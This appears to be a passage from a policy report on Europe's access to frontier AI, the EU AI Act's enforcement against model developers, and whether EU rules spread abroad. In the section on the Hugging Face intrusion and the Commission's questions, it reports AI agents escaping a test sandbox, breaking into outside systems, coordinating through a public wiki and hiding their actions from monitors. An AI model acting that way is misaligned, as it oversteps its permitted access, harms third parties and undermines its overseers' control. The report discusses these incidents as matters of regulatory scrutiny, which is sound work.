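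However, the Chinese developers of the best open models may stop publishing them. The shared model that Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose, one or two steps behind the frontier, would address this risk and cost much less than catching up. If the cost of training a frontier model grows 2.4-fold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, then matching what the leaders spent on a training run a year ago costs about 42 percent of what they spend now, and matching what they spent two years ago costs about 17 percent. Better methods should reduce the cost further.

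Building up the staff and computers for a European model would also take years, and the model would need a successor every year to stay the same distance behind the leading models. Europe lacks both large data centres and the power generation to run them. European experts quoted by The Decoder called the shutdown a wake-up call but disagreed about how to respond. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing their models, a European model would have to compete with better ones that are free to download. It would be valuable because it would still be available if those companies stopped, and because public bodies could inspect its training. It would not help a cyber defender who needs the strongest system available today.

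### The strategy for transformative AI and the 15 percent target

The most ambitious proposals combine these ideas. *Europe 2031*, a scenario of the continent's future with AI, appeared in June, the month of the cut-off. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) followed in September. Monika Schnitzer, an economist at LMU Munich, convened its council of senior experts, which included the economists Daron Acemoglu and Philippe Aghion, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager. No company, government or EU institution funded the work. The strategy is not a consensus document, so council members may not support every recommendation. Leicht was one of its research leads, so its agreement with him on access is not independent support for his view.

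The strategy starts from the claim that Europe is fully exposed to the dangers of advanced AI but on course to receive only a small share of the benefits. It treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial, and considers both securing foreign models and developing European ones. It concentrates on foreign models because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. Securing access is the first of its three pillars, followed by economic strength and safety. It does not cover how to speed up adoption or how to distribute the gains. It therefore complements the Commission's Apply AI Strategy, which covers the use of AI in hospitals and factories at length but has little on what happens if Europe loses access to the models.

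Its target for computing power is 15 percent of the world's total by 2030, the same as in Snabe's industrial AI blueprint and up from less than 5 percent in 2026. Europe would have to more than triple its capacity to meet the target, because the world's total keeps growing. If the world has 100 units of compute, Europe has five of them, and the total doubles every year for four years, Europe would need 240 of the world's 1,600 units, a 48-fold increase. It would have to install almost 16 percent of all the capacity added over those four years.

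The cost would far exceed current plans. Five American companies were expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, and 15 percent of that is $105 billion in a single year. The EU hopes to raise €30 billion in total for its AI Gigafactories. Private companies would have to pay for most of the rest, and they would also need sites, permits, grid connections and chips, nearly all of which American companies design. The United States could restrict access to chips as well, though it cannot easily disable those already installed.

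More computing power would not have restored access to Fable in June, because Anthropic holds the model's parameters and the order applied to users wherever the computers were. A European data centre also helps little if an American company owns it and has to obey an American order. Compute protects Europe only if Europe also has a model it is free to run. It could also give Europe bargaining power if American developers run short of capacity at home and want to build in Europe. An import agreement could then exchange sites and electricity for guaranteed access.

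The target is hard to justify as insurance alone on the figures used here. If the fallback saves $155 billion in a year without American models, spending $105 billion a year on it pays off only if the chance of such a year is above 68 percent. This calculation overstates the case against the target, because data centres also earn money in ordinary years, and the insurance costs only what they fail to earn back. The result also depends on how much AI is worth. If Europe's gains were ten times as large, which is closer to the transformation Leicht expects, a 7 percent chance would be enough.

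Jo Caudron, a Belgian digital strategist, has responded to such plans by arguing that Europe should leave this race. Leaving would save Europe enormous sums if AI progress slows or cheap models stay close to the frontier, and it could spend the money on retraining workers and reorganising hospitals. But Europe could find out too late that the frontier mattered, because data centres and power lines take years to build. Even a country that never intends to train a frontier model still needs the cheaper precautions: a second supplier, a tested open model and enough computers to keep its essential services running when an order like the one of 12 June arrives.

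## The EU's rules for general-purpose models and their first enforcement

In June 2026 the American government took two models off the market with one letter. Since 2 August the European Commission has had a comparable power over models offered in the EU, under a law that covers American and Chinese developers as well as European ones. By early December the Commission had sent developers several rounds of questions but had not announced any orders or fines.

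### How the AI Act reaches developers abroad

Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. A company in San Francisco that sells a firm in Lyon access to its model has duties towards the Commission, and can escape them only by leaving the European market.

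Providers of general-purpose models must document how the model works and give the firms that build products on it the information they need. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content, according to OPI, the Greek copyright authority. A developer that publishes its model under an open licence is exempt from the documentation duties but must still meet the copyright ones.

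The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The Commission's list of these risks includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as McNeil reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The exemption for open licences does not cover these models.

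The law presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations of training compute, which frontier models far exceed. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* lists some of the criteria, including the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset and the number of registered users.

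### The Code of Practice

The law tells developers to reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. Independent experts filled the gap with a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts 40 measures in it, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter matters only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. It sets out a process:

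1. The developer writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks and how much risk it will accept.
2. It identifies the systemic risks of each model and tests for them, normally with help from outside evaluators.
3. It compares the results with its own limits and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on the model by the time of release.
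5. After release it monitors how people use the model and reports serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days.

The developer therefore sets its own limits. The AI Office can object that a limit is too lax or that the tests were poor, but the code contains no list of abilities that a model must not have.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest of the code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of it. The list includes no major Chinese developer, so the companies behind the best open-weight models are missing.

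Meta and the Chinese developers still have to obey the law. Signing the code only gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but its *General FAQ* warns that a company loses these benefits for any chapter it leaves out. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information and have to explain their methods in more detail, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). If the Commission fines a signatory, it has to take the company's commitments under the code into account.

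Signing the code does not prove compliance. The Commission can still conclude that a signatory broke its promises, or that it kept them formally while its model remained dangerous. The code also does not bind the EU's courts, which are the final authority on what the law means.

### What the Commission can do

The duties took effect in August 2025. For the first year the Commission could only talk to developers about them, but it can now use four enforcement powers.

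| Power | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Demand information (Article 91) | Require documents and answers from a developer |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint experts to do so, with access through the developer's interface or to the source code |
| Order measures (Article 93) | Require a developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

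The Commission can fine a developer without proving that its model is dangerous. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer also risks a fine if it gives incomplete or misleading answers, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the previous year's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum above €9 billion. Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, the maximum is low relative to current revenue for a fast-growing company like Anthropic, whose revenue doubled in a single quarter of 2026.

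Before ordering measures, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers commitments. The Commission can then make these binding and close the case, much as it does in competition law. Before imposing a fine, it must show the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The detailed procedures came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

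A recall is the strongest of these measures, but it would work badly against open-weight models. The Commission could order a Chinese developer to stop offering a model in Europe, but it could not retrieve the copies that Europeans had already downloaded. A recall would work against a model like Claude, which runs only on servers its developer controls. But unlike a fine, it would cut European hospitals and companies off from the model, as happened in June, this time on the orders of their own authorities.

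The AI Office is small for this work. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission wants to add 38 people, but this depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommends that at least 160 people should be supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

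### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Two weeks before the powers took effect, an incident involving OpenAI's agents gave the Commission a case. Hugging Face, an American company with French founders, runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

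OpenAI had been testing the models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from real systems, when they escaped and compromised part of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's service. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Technical details presented in August showed many copies of the models sharing ways to break in, rather than a single rogue agent, according to Küsters' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*.

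In September, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the case in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate lesson it drew is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel worries more that agents trained with today's methods may develop their own goals, deliberately disobey safety instructions and hide what they do. By then, Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

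Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高雅 reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). But a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act.

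Both accounts can be true. The Commission may have received a confidential notice while members of the Parliament and the public had to wait for the blog. If so, the reporting duty worked, but it did not inform the public. The notice would also have contained only what OpenAI chose to include. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, points out that almost everything known about the incident comes from the company responsible for it.

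### From the first requests to the November questions

The Commission first used its powers on Monday 24 August, when it sent out requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His law firm represents AI companies in the EU, so he probably saw the letters. The requests became public on Wednesday 26 August, when Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had used the powers for the first time "this week".

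The Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The Commission also asked some developers, only among those with the most advanced models, about safety and security. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

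Formally, each letter was a "simple request for information", the mildest step available to the Commission. If a company does not reply, the Commission can issue a second demand and then fine it for not answering.

OpenAI and Anthropic may not have received the August letters. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen (2026) likewise reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that most requests went to companies that had no informal exchange with the AI Office.

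The tone hardened in September, when further incidents came to light. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report about it, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks, so it is unclear whether the company met its duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

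On 11 September researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages. The same day Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents, but Regnier did not threaten to recall any specific model.

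By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic as well, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient, Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October.

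In November the Commission sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

In four months the Commission had therefore used the first of its four powers repeatedly but had not publicly used the other three. This is not unusually slow. Christoph compares it with enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law took effect for large platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined no platform in the first year.

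### Whether the law covers models in testing

The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before its release, so it may not cover an agent that escapes during a test at all. Küsters thinks it probably does not cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

There are two arguments that the exemption did not fully cover OpenAI's testing. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers are part of the real world. But OpenAI did not intend to test its models there, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained environment. Second, one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to assess and reduce that model's risks even if the stronger, unreleased model it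 was testing alongside was exempt.

On a strict reading, the AI Act gives the Commission no power over the developer of a model that was never on the EU market, even if the model causes harm in the EU. For example, a model that a developer uses only for its own research could escape and shut down a Dutch hospital. Dutch criminal and liability law would still apply, but only after the damage. This gap matters more as developers rely more on internal models.

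Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If OpenAI or Anthropic disagrees, it can refuse to answer and let the EU's courts decide. Neither had publicly refused by early December. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiry as a test of whether the law covers escaped models, and any fine would probably depend on that.

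### What developers have changed

The rules have changed what developers tell the Commission. OpenAI filed a report on the Graz wiki with a regulator in Brussels, and both OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents about how they contain and test their models. Without the AI Act, an American company would be unlikely to have done this for a foreign authority. The change in conduct is real but small, because it does not alter any model.

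Changes in how developers train, test or release their models are much harder to find. The most obvious candidate is OpenAI's decision, after the Hugging Face intrusion, to pause the development and testing of its advanced models, including Astra, for two weeks and to tighten its monitoring (OECD, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face*, 2026). But the intrusion is enough to explain the pause, because a company whose agents have just broken into another business has reason to stop and check even without a European law.

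The safety frameworks that the code requires also predate it. Anthropic and OpenAI first published theirs in 2023, two years earlier. The code may have made later versions more detailed or harder to abandon, but showing this would require comparing the versions and ruling out the influence of California's law, which also requires a published framework.

It is harder to tell whether the law helped European testers gain access to models. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered the agency access to a Mythos model before the Commission could demand it, so the new powers did not compel the offer. But Pisonero Hernández reports that Virkkunen had already pointed out that access would become mandatory from August where necessary. A developer that knows it may soon have to open its model gains goodwill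 by doing so early. The law may therefore have influenced Anthropic's offer, alongside the company's wish to help defenders and to repair its relations with Europe after the June cut-off.

Developers have complied poorly with the copyright rules. Many published a summary of their training data with little detail, or no summary at all, and for a year they faced no risk of a fine for this.

### Leicht's case against regulating foreign developers

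Leicht predicted early in 2026 that the rules would achieve little. He calls the safety and security chapter a very effective tool, but he argues that once a rule becomes a real burden for a frontier developer, the company can turn to the American government, which will threaten retaliation until the Europeans back down. In his view, the Commission can therefore enforce only the rules that developers do not much mind.

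He also argues that a foreign regulation has the best chance of succeeding when few people are watching, because mid-level officials can agree on it quietly and companies get used to it before politicians object. He thinks this may be how the EU's privacy law succeeded. AI has since become a major political issue, and the American government now watches closely for foreign rules on American technology companies. He does not expect a Democratic president to welcome European regulation either.

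He also thinks the attempt does harm, because it lets opponents of American AI safety laws dismiss them as "European-style" and uses up European governments' bargaining power on rules that mostly benefit the rest of the world. He doubts that the AI Act adds enough transparency beyond California's SB 53 to justify the effort.

The United States has put pressure on the EU over its digital rules. When the Commission endorsed the Code of Practice in August 2025, the American government accused it of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). That December the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US Trade Representative then named European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in return, and the State Department barred the former commissioner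 Thierry Breton from entering the United States. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital markets. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports.

All of this concerned other laws or the code's launch. The Commission has not yet tried to make a frontier developer do anything expensive under the AI Act, so Leicht's main prediction is untested. Answering a questionnaire takes a company like OpenAI a few weeks of lawyers' time. An order to delay or retrain a profitable model would be a real test. The Commission's caution so far would be consistent with his theory, but it could also be because the office is small, four months into a new job and still collecting evidence.

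Some evidence counts against his view. The Commission kept fining American companies after the threats of December 2025, so the threats did not stop enforcement in general. It also gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule, although the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. When the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, neither publicly asked the US government for help.

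His argument about attention is only partly right. Developers did accept the code while few voters had heard of it, and the American government has watched European regulation more closely since. But the incidents of summer 2026 drew far more attention to AI and also made it harder for the companies to object to questions, because a developer whose agents have just attacked other firms would look bad asking its government to protect it from a European inquiry. This kind of attention helps a regulator for as long as people remember the incident.

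In the US, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The EU has responded by renewing its push for global rules, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. But the US president still controls trade policy and export licences, and the events of June showed that he can retaliate by cutting off access to models as well as by raising tariffs.

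On paper, the AI Act goes much further than California's SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation and gives no authority the power to test a model or take it off the market. But the Commission has not used these additional powers. As long as it only asks questions, Leicht's doubt about the extra benefit is reasonable.

### The case for full enforcement

In November the research and campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. Two members of the European Parliament joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI. They argue that the danger increased in 2026, when frontier models became capable of serious cyberattacks and systems that had escaped human control attacked computers in Europe.

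The letter asks governments to support every stage of enforcement. The Commission should follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. It should also be able to check what developers tell it, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own statements. For example, an inspector should be able to verify how much compute a company used or whether a model really got the reported test results. According to the letter, these measures would also benefit European companies.

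Other campaigners had made a similar appeal in July, before the powers took effect, arguing that the whole system depends on the Commission's willingness to impose penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the July appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus its few enforcement staff on the developers of the most capable models.

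The demand for verification is the strongest part of the letter. The Commission's knowledge of the Hugging Face intrusion comes largely from OpenAI, and its November questions again ask the companies to describe their own failures and improvements. Companies that want to look safe have a reason to make these descriptions favourable. A fine for misleading answers deters lying only if the Commission can detect the lies.

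The letter's weakness is that it asks for the whole range of powers without settling how the EU would withstand American retaliation. Some of these powers carry a much greater risk of retaliation than others. A recall would hurt European customers and invite a strong response from Washington. An evaluation would give the American government less to object to, because it would place little burden on the developer and take nothing from its users. It would also give the Commission evidence that did not come from the company. ENISA already has two of the most capable models to test, but the AI Office is still short of people who can judge what such tests show.

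## Whether EU rules for AI models spread to other countries and companies

The duties the EU places on frontier developers apply to models sold in Europe. They would matter far more if developers followed them everywhere, or if other governments put them into their own laws. EU rules on chemicals, privacy and phone chargers have spread in these ways. For AI, the clearest cases so far are a change Anthropic made worldwide, which has little to do with safety, and a South Korean law that resembles the EU's.

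### The Brussels Effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU without a treaty. A company that sells worldwide has to follow EU rules in Europe, and it follows them everywhere if keeping a second, laxer standard elsewhere would cost more than it saves. Dow Chemical announced in 2006 that it would apply the EU's chemicals law across its global operations. Apple switched its new iPhones to the USB-C charging port in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline, and sold the same design on other continents.

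Lawyers call this the de facto effect. In the de jure effect, another country's lawmakers adopt similar rules. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) explains how the de facto effect can lead to the de jure one. Guatemalan companies that had paid to meet the EU's AI rules would probably lobby their own government to impose the same costs on their competitors. Such lobbying is less likely with frontier models, because most countries have no frontier developer.

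Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, objects that people use the term loosely, and distinguishes both effects from cases where a law itself applies abroad. When the Commission questions OpenAI about a model on sale in Europe, for example, it is applying EU law directly, so the rules have not spread. Contracts can extend the law's reach. According to *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), African suppliers may have to show European customers how they manage AI even where the law does not clearly apply to them.

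### Bradford's conditions applied to AI

Bradford expects companies to adopt EU rules worldwide under five conditions:

1. The market is too valuable for companies to give up.
2. The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
3. Its rules are stricter than those of other governments, so that a company that obeys them also satisfies everyone else.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, rather than to something that can, such as capital.
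5. Companies cannot cheaply treat Europe differently from other markets.

The EU has 450 million consumers, so few developers would want to leave. But a developer short of computing power could sell the capacity it uses for European customers to customers elsewhere, so it would lose less than its full European revenue by leaving. Developers can also stay in Europe but withhold particular products. In its briefing *The EU AI Act*, the law firm Slaughter and May expects that some providers may delay features, or possibly whole products, for European customers.

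The EU only partly meets the second condition, because its AI Office has strong powers but few staff. The third condition depends on political will. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes how some European leaders called for a pause in the AI Act in 2025, while the American government was moving towards lighter oversight. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk systems but kept its rules for general-purpose models on schedule. On paper, the rules for general-purpose models remain stricter than Korea's or California's.

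The fourth condition clearly holds, since the duties apply no matter where a developer has its headquarters. Most of the disagreement is about the fifth condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

### Whether developers can limit compliance to Europe

Joel Christoph argued in April 2026 that companies can vary their compliance from market to market more easily under AI rules than they could under privacy rules. To obey the EU's privacy law, companies had to rebuild the systems that stored data and recorded people's consent, and it then made little sense to keep a weaker system running for other countries. In Schwab and colleagues' summary of his argument, an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documents that come with it. It would give European customers and regulators the full risk assessment and give others whatever their own laws require.

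The transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice calls for documentation of models distributed within the EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Once a developer has written the documents, sending them to another government takes almost no extra work, so avoiding that work is a weak reason to withhold them. The developer may have better reasons, such as keeping information from competitors or from people who might sue it.

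Marie Victoire Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, reached the opposite conclusion about the code's safety chapter. She argued that its measures apply to the model itself, so adapting them to each market would cost too much and the code would become the worldwide minimum for companies that sign it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists filtering the training data among the possible measures. If a developer removes instructions for growing dangerous viruses from that data, it would have to train a second model to sell an unfiltered version outside Europe.

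Slaughter and May says that even running different versions of a model in different regions often takes too much computing power. Leicht, who doubts that the EU can enforce its rules, also thinks that developing wholly separate AI products for the European market is infeasible. But the code's measures differ in how much they change the model.

| Measure | What it changes | Whether a developer can limit it to Europe |
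|---|---|---|
| Documents for regulators | Paperwork | Easily |
| Filters on requests and answers | Software around the model | Yes, by checking where the user is |
| Staged access | Who may use the model | Yes, country by country |
| Filtering of training data | The model itself | Only by training a second model |
| Protection of the parameters against theft | The computers that store the model | Hardly, since a thief needs only one copy |
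| Tests before release | What the developer knows about the model | The tests, hardly; the response to them, yes |

Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception, because reducing their risks could eventually require changes to the models themselves. He thinks the EU could then shape practice elsewhere, but only if it specified its requirements early enough. The code leaves developers considerable freedom to choose their safety measures, so a developer that wanted to limit its costs could rely on filters and staged access, which it can switch off outside Europe. Iradukunda is right about some of the code's measures, but the code does not guarantee that developers will use them.

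### What developers have changed worldwide

The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe one set of tests and limits for each model, with no separate set for Europe. This supports Iradukunda's view that developers manage these risks at the model level. It does not show that the EU caused this approach, because both companies published their first frameworks before the code existed.

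Later changes to developers' frameworks are more informative. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks its framework covers, two months after the final EU code had listed it as a risk to assess. If the code was the reason, the EU changed what a frontier developer tests for, which affects users everywhere. But Google DeepMind's researchers were already studying manipulation, so the company might have added it anyway. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped treating persuasion as a separate category in its framework in April 2025, even though drafts of the code already included manipulation.

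The use of outside testers is another possible sign. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the code would push developers towards safer practices, partly by requiring them to use external evaluators. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test frontier models before release, but under voluntary agreements with the developers. A January 2026 paper cited by Schwab and colleagues reported that these testers had inconsistent access and got days rather than weeks to do the work. The Commission could not yet enforce the rules then, so access may have improved since.

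The best evidence of a worldwide change comes from a different part of the AI Act, which since August 2026 has required providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Anthropic announced a technique for marking text, and Slaughter and May cite the company as a provider that made a change globally to comply with EU rules. Such techniques slightly alter which words a model chooses, creating a statistical pattern that a detection program can find. Anthropic says people cannot notice the difference, but many users objected to having their text altered at all.

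This counts as influence by the standard used here, since an EU rule led a frontier developer to change its product for users outside Europe. But it does little to settle the argument about safety measures. This kind of watermark is applied as the model generates text, so a developer could in principle switch it off for Americans.

The wording of the AI Act gives developers a reason to watermark all the text their models generate, not just text for EU customers. The Act also covers AI systems outside the EU if people use their output inside it, and Anthropic cannot know whether an American customer will send generated text to someone in Berlin. The Commission has said that incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU should not by itself trigger the duties. But providers do not know how to prove that a use was unforeseeable, so marking everything is safer. The duties that cover dangerous capabilities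 apply to models placed on the EU market and have no equivalent rule on output. The Act could therefore lead developers to watermark text worldwide without making their models safer.

Compliance reports written for the EU could also spread to other countries if the EU made them useful enough. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, says a company can write its report for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators can use. He wants the AI Office to require a standard summary of each safety evaluation, covering the model version, the testers' access, their methods and the hazards they examined. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge the result without repeating the test. This would help most in countries that import AI and cannot evaluate frontier models themselves.

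### Few governments have copied the AI Act

European policymakers meant the AI Act to be a model for the world, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written while the law was still a proposal, predicted that Europe alone would not set a comprehensive international standard. So far the prediction has held up well. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found two laws in Peru that followed the EU's approach and similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil.

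Canada's AI bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues did not expect Canada to regulate AI across the economy, because the government was prioritising commercial use. Brazil's bill has been before its congress since 2023. Chile's government proposed a law closely modelled on the AI Act, but universities, companies and civil society groups opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

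*Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) compares the Brussels Effect with "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different approaches and learn from one another, and finds that the AI Act fits the second theory better. The EU could still influence other countries by giving them ideas to adapt, but this influence would be harder to trace, because a government can take an idea from several places at once.

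### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how much of this regulation exists outside the United States and China. They examined 20 jurisdictions: the EU, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland in Europe; Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru in the Americas; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; and Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia in Asia and the Pacific. They chose these jurisdictions to cover different regions, and partly according to which languages they could read.

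Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills concerning general-purpose AI. They included a document if it defined this kind of AI or addressed risks specific to it, such as loss of control. This left 101 documents. They then looked for provisions in four areas:

- assessment of systemic risks
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them
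- prohibitions, and the monitoring needed to detect breaches
- reporting of serious incidents

For each provision, the researchers recorded who has to act, at what stage, and whether the duty is legally binding. An AI model proposed most of the classifications, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. When a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded an absence, so that readers could tell a gap in the law from a gap in the research. They recorded 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

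Sixteen of the twenty governments have provisions in at least three of the four areas, although the paper's conclusion gives the number as fifteen. The difference seems to be Germany, which has provisions in three areas only if EU law counts. South Africa has none in any area, because its government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

Only 85 of these 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are binding, meaning that they are in laws that are in force. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. The EU has 26, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. The British provisions are all in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime, and none imposes a duty on providers of general-purpose models.

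The gap is widest for evaluation. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation, of which six are binding. Four of the six require somebody to carry out an evaluation, and two apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and the other in South Korea. Ninety of the 136 let the organisation responsible for the model or system assess itself. Most provisions that call for safety tests do not define what a model must do to pass.

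The results also suggest that other governments find the EU's category of high-risk systems, which depends on how people use AI, more useful than its category of general-purpose models. Several have adopted the high-risk category, but no government in the sample outside the EU has adopted the general-purpose category by name. Only the EU and South Korea base any duties on a property of the model itself, such as the compute used to train it. Everywhere else, the rules mostly depend on a company's role or how it uses AI, so they apply to hospitals, banks, online platforms and public bodies.

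The study was not designed to test the Brussels Effect, and two laws may be similar because they have a common source. It also records only what documents require, so it cannot show whether anyone complies. This can make weak rules look weaker than they are. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, a recommendation from the consumer agency led commercial websites to label their chatbots as AI, although industry at first resisted it.

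The counts also have limits. The researchers created one record for each section of a document, so a long document can score higher than a short, demanding one. They took their four areas and definitions partly from the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. The sample is not representative, leaves out military AI and ends on 30 July 2026. They also relied on translation for documents in Korean, which matters because South Korea is the main exception to their findings.

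### South Korea's Framework Act

South Korea passed its Framework Act on AI in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the AI industry and places duties on companies. Like EU law, it has one set of rules for sensitive uses, such as healthcare and hiring, and another for the most powerful AI.

South Korea's rules for powerful AI apply above 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's strictest duties but not Korea's rules for powerful AI. Passing the threshold is normally enough in the EU, while the decree that implements the Korean law also requires the AI to be at the state of the art and pose a sufficiently severe risk.

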